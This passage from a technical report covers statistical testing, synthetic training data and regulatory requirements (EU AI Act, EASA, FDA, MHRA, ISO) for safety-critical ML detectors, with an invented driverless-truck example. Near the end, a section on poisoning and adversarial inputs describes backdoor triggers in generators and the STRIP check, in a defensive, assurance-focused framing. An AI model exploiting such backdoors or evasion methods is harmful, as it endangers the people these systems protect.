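These are minimum numbers, and a detector that meets the requirement can still fail the test. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who plans for exactly 299 cases therefore needs either luck or a detector much better than the requirement.

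### When the arithmetic doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they are representative of what the system will encounter, and that the model doesn't change. All three assumptions often fail.

Video frames are the most common source of false precision. Suppose a detector has no misses on 3,000 test images, but the images show only 30 people, in 100 frames each. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. If the detector's errors depend mostly on the person's clothing, posture and background, the test set has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5%.

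The same problem affects systems that combine frames. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that can't meet its accuracy requirement on every frame, so it takes a majority vote over several consecutive ones. Suppose it is right on 80% of single frames. If its errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be wrong about 6% of the time. But voting doesn't help when the detector misses the same person in every frame, and if all its errors were like this, the error rate would stay at 20%.

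Verification data under AMLAS are usually unrepresentative by design. Paterson and colleagues want them to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, go further and treat a drop in measured performance as a sign that new test data are useful. Such a set is good for finding failures, but its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in service. The developer needs a second set, drawn at random from the conditions of use, to support a claim about how often the system fails.

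A random sample may contain hardly any dangerous cases. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a child running into the road, 299 random encounters will probably include none. The 299 successes then support no claim about such cases, so the developer has to test them separately.

The model may also change between testing and deployment. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a smaller version of the model, with its weights stored less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the hardware that will run it. Retraining on new data changes the model much more, and strictly speaking the count of successful cases restarts from zero. Even if the weights stay the same, a new camera or a different season can make the old sample unrepresentative.

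### Keeping the test data away from the generator

A real test image isn't independent evidence if it was used to train the generator, or any network that restyles or screens the generator's output. Development and test data should be split by source. For medical images, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that development and verification data could come from different hospitals. For vehicles, the equivalent would be different routes, vehicles and dates.

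This is harder with a third-party generator trained on images from the web, because those images may include any public test set. The safest test data are then unpublished recordings or recordings made after the generator's release.

Developers can also leak test data without copying any images. If they choose a detection threshold, a mixture of real and synthetic data, or the best of 16 models by looking at test results, they have tuned the system to the test data. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to hide the verification data from developers, who might otherwise find workarounds for specific examples instead of solving the general problem.

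Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely, even when each test uses new data. If every version of a detector has a true failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing a fresh test of 299 cases by luck, and after ten versions there is a 40% chance that at least one has passed. Reusing the same 299 cases is worse, because developers can fix the particular failures they saw. The safety case should therefore report every test, including those that earlier versions failed, and the final version should be tested on cases that were not used to test any earlier version.

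### Adding simulated cases to a small real sample

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects many automatic labels using a few human ones, can also combine simulated tests with real ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method's confidence intervals can be valid without assumptions about how accurate the predictions are. Badithela and colleagues applied the method to robots that handle objects. They randomly sampled many real situations, recreated each one in a simulator, and randomly chose a few to run on the real robot too.

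Let $Y_i$ be the real result in situation $i$, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let $f_i$ be the result in the simulated copy. If $n$ situations have both results and another $N$ have only the simulated one, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\lambda f_i\big)$$

$\lambda$ sets the simulator's weight, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary average of the real trials. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is biased, because the second term removes the bias on average. The method in *PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ automatically.

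The gain depends on whether the simulator fails in the same situations as the real system. With unlimited simulated runs and the best $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the real trials alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the real trials, and a correlation of about 0.7 saves half. Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% in their experiments, and they describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Matching the overall failure rate isn't enough. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that real and synthetic tests can give similar estimates while detecting very different failures.

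According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), for an interval to be valid, the cases with real results and those without must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the predictor must be independent of the data used for the inference. For a safety claim, that distribution has to be the one the system encounters in service.

Scenes invented by a generator don't meet this condition. Suppose a developer has 300 real scenes and 100,000 synthetic ones that don't correspond to any real situation. The first term then measures failures on synthetic scenes, while the correction is computed from real ones. The correction doesn't remove the difference between the two sets of scenes, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

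Tuning the simulator on the same real results breaks the second part of the condition. The simulator will match those results better than it matches new ones, so the correction will be too small. A simple solution is to tune on separate real data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a more efficient method that uses one small labelled set both to train the predictor and to correct its errors.

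Even when the method is applied validly, it helps little with rare failures. Suppose the real system and the simulator both succeed in all 50 paired trials, and the simulator fails in 0.2% of 100,000 further runs. Every correction is zero, so a textbook interval based on the normal distribution would put the real failure rate at almost exactly 0.2%. But 50 real trials can't rule out that the real system fails in up to 5.8% of situations that the simulator passes, so a cautious upper bound on the real failure rate is about 6%. Badithela and colleagues avoid this mistake by using intervals designed for small samples. Even with these intervals, the developer needs at least 299 paired trials to show that failures missed by the simulator occur in fewer than 1% of situations.

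### Monitoring in service

Tests before release can't cover every condition, so the safety argument has to continue while the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues distinguish offline monitoring from online monitoring, which checks the system as it runs. For example, if the safety case for a pedestrian detector assumes daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

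Offline monitoring checks for changes that could make the safety requirements themselves wrong. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have scored those cases as successes.

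Synthetic training data make online monitoring harder. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking that inputs stay close to the training distribution. But Odunlami and colleagues could almost always tell synthetic images from real ones, so if most of the training images are synthetic, ordinary real images may all look unusual to the monitor. It would then raise constant alarms, or the developer would loosen it until it let strange inputs through as well. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold on real images from the conditions of use.

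The monitor needs testing too. Sahu and Carlan propose using the failures it doesn't catch to measure the remaining risk. If a detector misses 1% of people and the monitor catches 80% of those misses, 0.2% of people still go undetected. But if the detector missed nobody in 300 tests, the developer has no misses with which to measure the 80%. The developer can test the monitor on the mistakes of an earlier version of the detector, but those may be easier to catch.

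Service records can also understate how often a system fails. A car that drives past an undetected pedestrian without hitting her may record nothing unusual. To find such missed detections, the operator needs a second sensor, or people who review randomly chosen recordings.

### An illustrative case: people in snow

The following example and its figures are invented. A driverless truck moves containers around a fenced depot at up to 20 km/h. Engineers trained its camera-based detector on 40,000 synthetic images of people in snow and 1,500 real ones. If the truck reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s² on packed snow, it needs 10.5 metres to stop, so the engineers require it to detect anyone in its path at 15 metres or more. A radar can also stop the truck.

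| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 15 metres is early enough | Braking tests on packed snow at the depot | Ice would lengthen the stopping distance |
| The synthetic images are fit for training | Provenance records, and better results on real images than a model trained on the 1,500 real images alone | The generator mostly shows people standing or walking |
| The detector misses fewer than 1% of people | No misses in 300 real encounters, chosen at random from a winter of driving by humans and never used for development | Few unusual postures |
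| The truck rarely brakes for nothing | No false stops in 300 hours of real driving, which puts the rate below one per 100 hours | All the driving took place at one depot |

Even if every claim holds, a 1% miss rate may be too high. If the truck met ten people a day on 100 snowy days, it could miss up to ten of them each winter. The radar should prevent most of the resulting collisions. If it also missed 1% of people, and its misses were independent of the camera's, both would miss the same person about once in ten winters. But heavy snow can impair both sensors at once, and 300 encounters in which at least one sensor worked show only that joint failures occur in fewer than 1% of cases. The estimate of once in ten winters therefore depends on independence, which nobody has measured.

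The strongest counter-argument is that the system may miss a worker who has slipped and is lying in the snow. The generator rarely shows anyone in that position, the radar may fail to detect something so low, and the worker may be unable to move out of the way. If one encounter in 200 is of this kind, a detector that misses every such person still has a 22% chance of passing the main test. The developer therefore stages 59 further cases with volunteers and dummies, in different clothes and partly covered by snow. If the system detects all of them, the miss rate for people lying down is below 5%, provided the staged cases resemble real accidents.

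The depot restricts the truck to daylight, light snowfall and ice-free lanes. It also fences off the lanes so that the truck meets about 20 people each winter instead of 1,000. At a miss rate of 1%, the expected number of misses is at most 0.2 per winter, even if the radar contributes nothing. These restrictions support the safety case more than any plausible number of extra synthetic images would, because they don't depend on the detector.

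In service, the truck stops if its sensors detect darkness, heavy snow, ice or a dirty lens. Staff review every case where the camera and radar disagree, and a random sample of other recordings. After a confirmed miss, a human driver takes over until engineers find the cause. A retrained detector must pass tests on new real encounters before the depot installs it.

At 20 encounters a winter, the truck would need 15 winters to produce another 300 cases. The developer can collect them faster by fitting the same camera and detector to trucks with human drivers. On those trucks, the detector records what it would have done but does not control the brakes.

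## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Regulators mostly ask developers for data that represent the conditions of use, test data kept separate from training data, and records of where the data came from. Few of their texts specify what a developer must show about synthetic data. None of the main texts gives a number for how closely synthetic data must match real data, how much of the test evidence may be synthetic, or how many attacks a model must withstand. The manufacturer usually proposes those numbers, and an assessor decides whether to accept them.

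### Which texts are binding?

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. Article 10 sets requirements for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, and Article 15 sets requirements for the systems' accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers don't have to comply with either article yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

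Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the two articles don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules under the separate laws for those products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun this work for aviation with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the part of the Act containing Articles 10 and 15. A three-month consultation opened in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA plans a second proposal to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list the second proposal among its recent work.

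EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for these rules, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend and builds on EASA's March 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. That guidance is therefore the best available indication of what the rules will require. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA says the guidance is neither definitive nor detailed, but can refer to it in an individual certification project, so an applicant may have to meet it in practice. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft successor that adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, as well as Level 3 AI, which may operate while the human user is absent. The comment period closed on 12 August.

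The fullest treatment of synthetic data for medical devices is *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), which has no legal force. It reports the conclusions of an expert group convened by the UK regulator MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think-tank at the University of Cambridge, and calls them considerations, not official guidance. They concentrate on tabular data for predicting risk or supporting clinical decisions. Images and free text are outside the scope, so the conclusions do not cover the synthetic X-rays and CT scans described earlier. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, though FDA guidance, whether draft or final, consists of recommendations.

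Carmakers work with two voluntary texts from the standards body ISO. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) lists it among the emerging standards for assuring autonomous systems. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. A contract can make either text compulsory. The UN regulation on automated driving will bind manufacturers directly in the countries that apply it.

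| Text | Status | Synthetic data in general | Synthetic test evidence | Poisoning and adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA and PHG considerations | Not official guidance | The whole subject | Acceptable if justified | Not covered |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Recommendations | Defined in a separate FDA glossary | Test data must be independent of training data | Both named as threats |
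| EASA guidance, 2024 | Provisional | Allowed, to fill gaps | A complement to real data, with one exception | Both covered by objectives |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding, from 2027 and 2028 | Mentioned once, about privacy | No specific rule | Both covered |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Simulation is one test method | One source among several | Outside the scope |

### What a developer has to show about the data

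Reich and colleagues base the acceptability of synthetic data on three principles. Fidelity is how well the data capture the statistical and structural properties of real data. Representativeness is whether they reflect the full diversity of the patients on whom the device will be used. Transparency requires the manufacturer to explain how and why it generated the data and what assumptions it made. A dataset can meet one principle but not another. For example, a perfect imitation of one hospital's records has high fidelity, but it doesn't represent a country whose other hospitals treat older and poorer patients.

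The considerations are questions for the manufacturer, and several match problems that researchers have measured. The manufacturer should ask whether the generator amplifies biases in its source data, whether synthetic records have leaked between training and testing, and what protects the device from model collapse if it is trained repeatedly on synthetic data. Other questions concern extrapolation, such as how to stop a generator from producing records of patients who could not exist. Reich and colleagues want synthetic data that supplement a small real sample to be checked against real records, with human experts reviewing the result.

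They also ask how heavily the evidence relies on synthetic data, and distinguish four levels:

- Level 1: synthetic data supplement a real dataset that is already large.
- Level 2: synthetic data, together with expert knowledge or a model of the underlying process, fill gaps in the real data.
- Level 3: the developer interpolates or boosts limited real data to produce more.
- Level 4: the developer relies mainly on synthetic data, without further real evidence or adjustments by experts.

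Reliance on synthetic data should generally fall as the risk of the device rises. In their view, evidence for a regulator should not be purely synthetic in most cases, and a manufacturer that submits purely synthetic evidence needs a very strong justification and must state the evidence's limits. They don't say which level of reliance is acceptable for which class of device.

The levels can also mislead if a manufacturer applies them only to the dataset as a whole. Suppose a hospital dataset has 100,000 real records, including 40 from patients under 30, and the manufacturer adds 2,000 synthetic records for that age group. Synthetic records then make up 2% of the whole dataset, which looks like Level 1, but 98% of the records for patients under 30, which is much closer to Level 4. A safety assessor should therefore ask for the level in each group that matters.

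Their most contestable recommendation is to put fidelity ahead of privacy. They advise against suppressing records, aggregating them or using differential privacy while generating the data, and would instead protect patients by restricting access. Their technical reason is good, because privacy noise distorts rare cases most. With a privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to a count. This makes no practical difference to a group of 5,000 patients, but a group of five with a rare drug reaction could easily appear as two or eight, and there is a 4% chance that the noisy count is zero or less.

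However, privacy is the main reason for using synthetic data in medicine. If only authorised staff in a secure system may see the synthetic records, the hospital could often give the same staff the real ones. The recommendation to restrict access makes most sense when the developer wants synthetic data for another reason, such as filling a gap in the real data. Restricting access also makes outside scrutiny harder, since a researcher who doubts the data can't simply download them.

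EASA's requirements for data are more technical, and mostly apply to both real and synthetic data. They include relevance to the intended use, accuracy, completeness, representativeness, and traceability from the origin of the data through every processing step. An applicant may add synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors where real data leave gaps. An applicant can check completeness by dividing the conditions of use into cells, such as a range of altitudes combined with a range of visibility, and counting the examples in each, though EASA doesn't specify how many a cell needs. A generator could fill every cell, as with Hawkins and colleagues' road-sign combinations, so the count is informative only if it separates real from synthetic examples.

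EASA describes checking representativeness with a function $D$ that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Odunlami and colleagues found that a trained network can tell synthetic images from real ones almost perfectly, so synthetic images might fail such a check even if they are useful. An applicant would have to design $D$ to ignore harmless differences and convince EASA that those differences are harmless.

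The traceability requirement leaves a gap for downloaded generators. When data come from outside the company, the applicant can treat a later stage as their origin if it explains how the source was managed up to that point. An applicant could perhaps start the record with the images as delivered and describe the generator only in general terms. If researchers later found a backdoor in one version of the generator, the record might not show whether that version produced the images.

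Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The 2024 text mentions synthetic data only once, in a provision that lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. This provision treats synthetic data as a way to protect privacy and adds no condition on their quality. The general requirements still apply, so a developer would have to show, for example, that generated rain is representative of real rain, but the Act doesn't describe how.

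The Act is more specific about general-purpose models, such as large language models, whose developers must publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the developer must state on the official form whether it, or someone on its behalf, generated synthetic data for training, what type of data they were and which models on the market produced them. If the data came from models that are not on the market, the developer also gives a general description of those models' training data, if this is known and necessary. Articles 10 and 15 contain no such list for high-risk systems. The maker of a diagnostic device may therefore be able to learn more about the synthetic data used to train a language model it buys than a hospital can learn about the synthetic data used to develop the device.

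The ISO/IEC 5259 series, a set of voluntary standards on data quality for machine learning, provides some of the missing method. It defines measures for properties such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and describes how an organisation should manage them, but the organisation chooses the target values. Measures designed for real data can overstate the quality of generated data. For example, a generator usually fills in every cell of a table, so its output would score 100% for completeness if that were measured by counting missing values.

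### Synthetic data as test evidence

Both the UK expert group and EASA prefer real test data but allow some use of synthetic data. Reich and colleagues call unseen real data the gold standard for testing a device before it goes on sale. They say a regulator may accept a synthetic test set if the manufacturer justifies it, and that synthetic cases could help estimate performance in rare, high-risk situations. EASA says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for instance at or beyond an aircraft's permitted flight limits.

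EASA makes one exception for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of a slower and more accurate computer model. A developer may test a surrogate entirely on output from the accurate model. This is reasonable because the surrogate is meant to reproduce that output, so the synthetic data are the correct answers. Such testing does not show whether the accurate model matches reality.

The FDA's glossary, which Reich and colleagues quote, states that test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. The AI Act also treats testing as an independent evaluation, and it does not rule out synthetic data. ISO 21448 lets manufacturers combine simulation with track and road tests. None of these texts sets a minimum share of real cases.

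EASA's rule on independence is the closest to a numerical requirement. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is clear and easy to check, but taken literally, it would allow a generator trained on the test images to supply the training data. An assessor therefore has to check whether the sets share sources as well as files.

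Another of EASA's objectives increases the need for real test data. An applicant has to provide a limit on how much worse a model may do in service than in training, known as a generalisation bound. EASA's example of such a limit is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is, and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. For a network with $d$ of one million, trained on 10 million images, the limit at $\delta = 0.05$ is about 0.55. The error rate in service could then be 55 percentage points higher than in training, which is no use to anyone. Reducing the limit to one point would take about 124 billion images.

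EASA acknowledges that these limits are often far too loose for neural networks, and suggests deriving one from a large test set instead. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence from about 15,000 independent test cases, whatever the model's error rate. Both methods require data from the same distribution as the inputs in service. If a developer enlarges the dataset with synthetic images, the tighter limit applies to the model's error on synthetic images, not to its error in service.

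EASA also warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one. Reich and colleagues are more willing to leave some questions open until a device is in use. They suggest that manufacturers collect data over the five years before a device's certificate is due for renewal, and say that regulators may accept some gaps in the evidence on that basis. This works for errors that somebody will notice, but a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for years or never be discovered.

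### Poisoning and adversarial inputs

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A poisoned image generator arguably counts as a pre-trained component used in training, although the wording fits a downloaded base model better. The article doesn't specify a threat model. Unless an assessor objects, a developer could therefore meet it with a defence against faint pixel changes without considering stickers on a sign.

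EASA sets three objectives that require the applicant to identify security risks that affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and verify that the measures work. EASA expects the applicant to consider poisoning, evasion (its term for attacks with adversarial inputs) and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker learns about a model by sending it carefully chosen inputs. EASA also acknowledges that no known protection works in every case and that a model's defences may weaken faster than those of ordinary aviation technology, so it wants systems to fail safely when a new kind of attack succeeds.

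EASA gives STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning before a model enters service. The tester blends an input with other images, and if the model's output stays the same whichever images are used, the input may contain a trigger. The check can detect poisoning only when the input contains the trigger, so it will reveal little before release unless the tester already has such an input.

Under EASA's guidance, applicants should also test the model on adversarial cases designed to disrupt it, and may use optimisation software to find them. EASA suggests adding these cases to the training data and retraining the model to make it more robust. It doesn't mention alongside this suggestion that such retraining can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did for most of the models Bunzel compared. But applicants must measure the trained model's performance on the test set, which should reveal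 a large loss.

The FDA's draft lists data poisoning and evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of internet-capable devices to show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, so part of this is a legal requirement. The UK considerations don't discuss attacks. Their questions concern accidental bias and error, so a manufacturer could answer all of them for a poisoned table without discovering the poisoning.

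For cars, ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under separate standards and another binding UN regulation. This division lets specialists handle each part, but data poisoning can be missed because it concerns both safety and security. A security team may protect the factory network and the car's software updates without examining rendered training images, while the safety team assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. Someone has to be responsible for checking them, but each team may think it is someone else's job.

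### Who should set the thresholds?

EASA leaves the acceptable levels of performance and robustness to the applicant, because they depend on the use. There is good evidence for this view. Peng and colleagues' model for retinal detachment, trained on synthetic data, did so much better on a public dataset than on a private one that it could pass or fail a minimum set by the regulator depending on which test set the manufacturer chose. A limit on the Fréchet inception distance would be worse, because that score depends so much on how it is computed. Manufacturers would also aim for whatever the regulator measured, even if that did not make the data more useful.

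Supporters of central thresholds argue that manufacturers have a commercial interest in setting easy targets. Suppose one company requires its detector to find 95% of pedestrians and another requires 99%. Both can report that their products meet their requirements, although the first may miss five times as many people. An assessor who thinks 95% is too low has no published figure to cite, and an assessor in another country may accept it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to come with a statement of their accuracy, which lets buyers compare products but doesn't stop manufacturers from selling inaccurate ones.

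In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that regulators must hold AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, and that the label "AI" doesn't justify less control. EASA replies in the same article that the proposed rules match the assurance requirements to the effect on safety, limit how critical a function AI may perform at first, and rule out systems that continue to learn in operation. These are also central limits, but they apply to what the system may do, not to the scores its data must reach.

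Much of the dispute depends on what the threshold measures. A limit on harm means the same thing for every product, unlike a limit on a dataset's statistics. Aviation already has limits on harm. For large aeroplanes, EASA's certification material allows a failure with "major" consequences no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Applicants following EASA's AI guidance derive the model's requirements from such limits. They choose a performance measure, convert it into a probability of failure, add a margin for inputs the model has not seen, and account for any later processing that catches mistakes. The accuracy required of the model therefore depends on the system's design.

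ISO 21448 works similarly but also lets the manufacturer set the limit on harm. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, for example from accident statistics, and derives a test target from it. If human drivers had a certain type of collision once in a million hours and the car had to do no worse, about three million hours without such a collision would support the claim with 95% confidence. The case for setting the limit centrally is stronger here, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question about a particular car.

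Regulators could also standardize how manufacturers report their results without setting the results they must achieve. The FDA's draft already asks for some of this, namely confidence intervals and separate results for different groups of patients. A rule could also require manufacturers to report the number of independent real cases in each condition and the share of the evidence that is synthetic. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* cites research arguing that a system with probabilistic outputs cannot be assured in the yes-or-no terms of classical safety engineering. A threshold for such a system therefore needs a confidence level as well as a failure rate.

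Even with an agreed limit on harm, showing that a system meets it can take a very large number of trials. Suppose a landing aid is allowed one failure in 100,000 flight hours, and each flight lasts two hours and has one landing. The limit is then one failure in 50,000 landings, and showing directly that the aid meets it would take about 150,000 landings without a failure. If a separate monitor catches 99% of the model's mistakes, the model itself may fail once in 500 landings, which takes only about 1,500 landings to show. But showing that the monitor catches 99% takes 299 mistakes, all of them caught. At one mistake in 500 landings, collecting that many would again take about 150,000 landings.

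The developer can collect 299 mistakes much sooner by provoking them with synthetic or adversarial inputs. The 99% figure then holds in service only if the monitor catches natural mistakes as reliably as provoked ones, and no regulator has said how much evidence is needed to show that it does.
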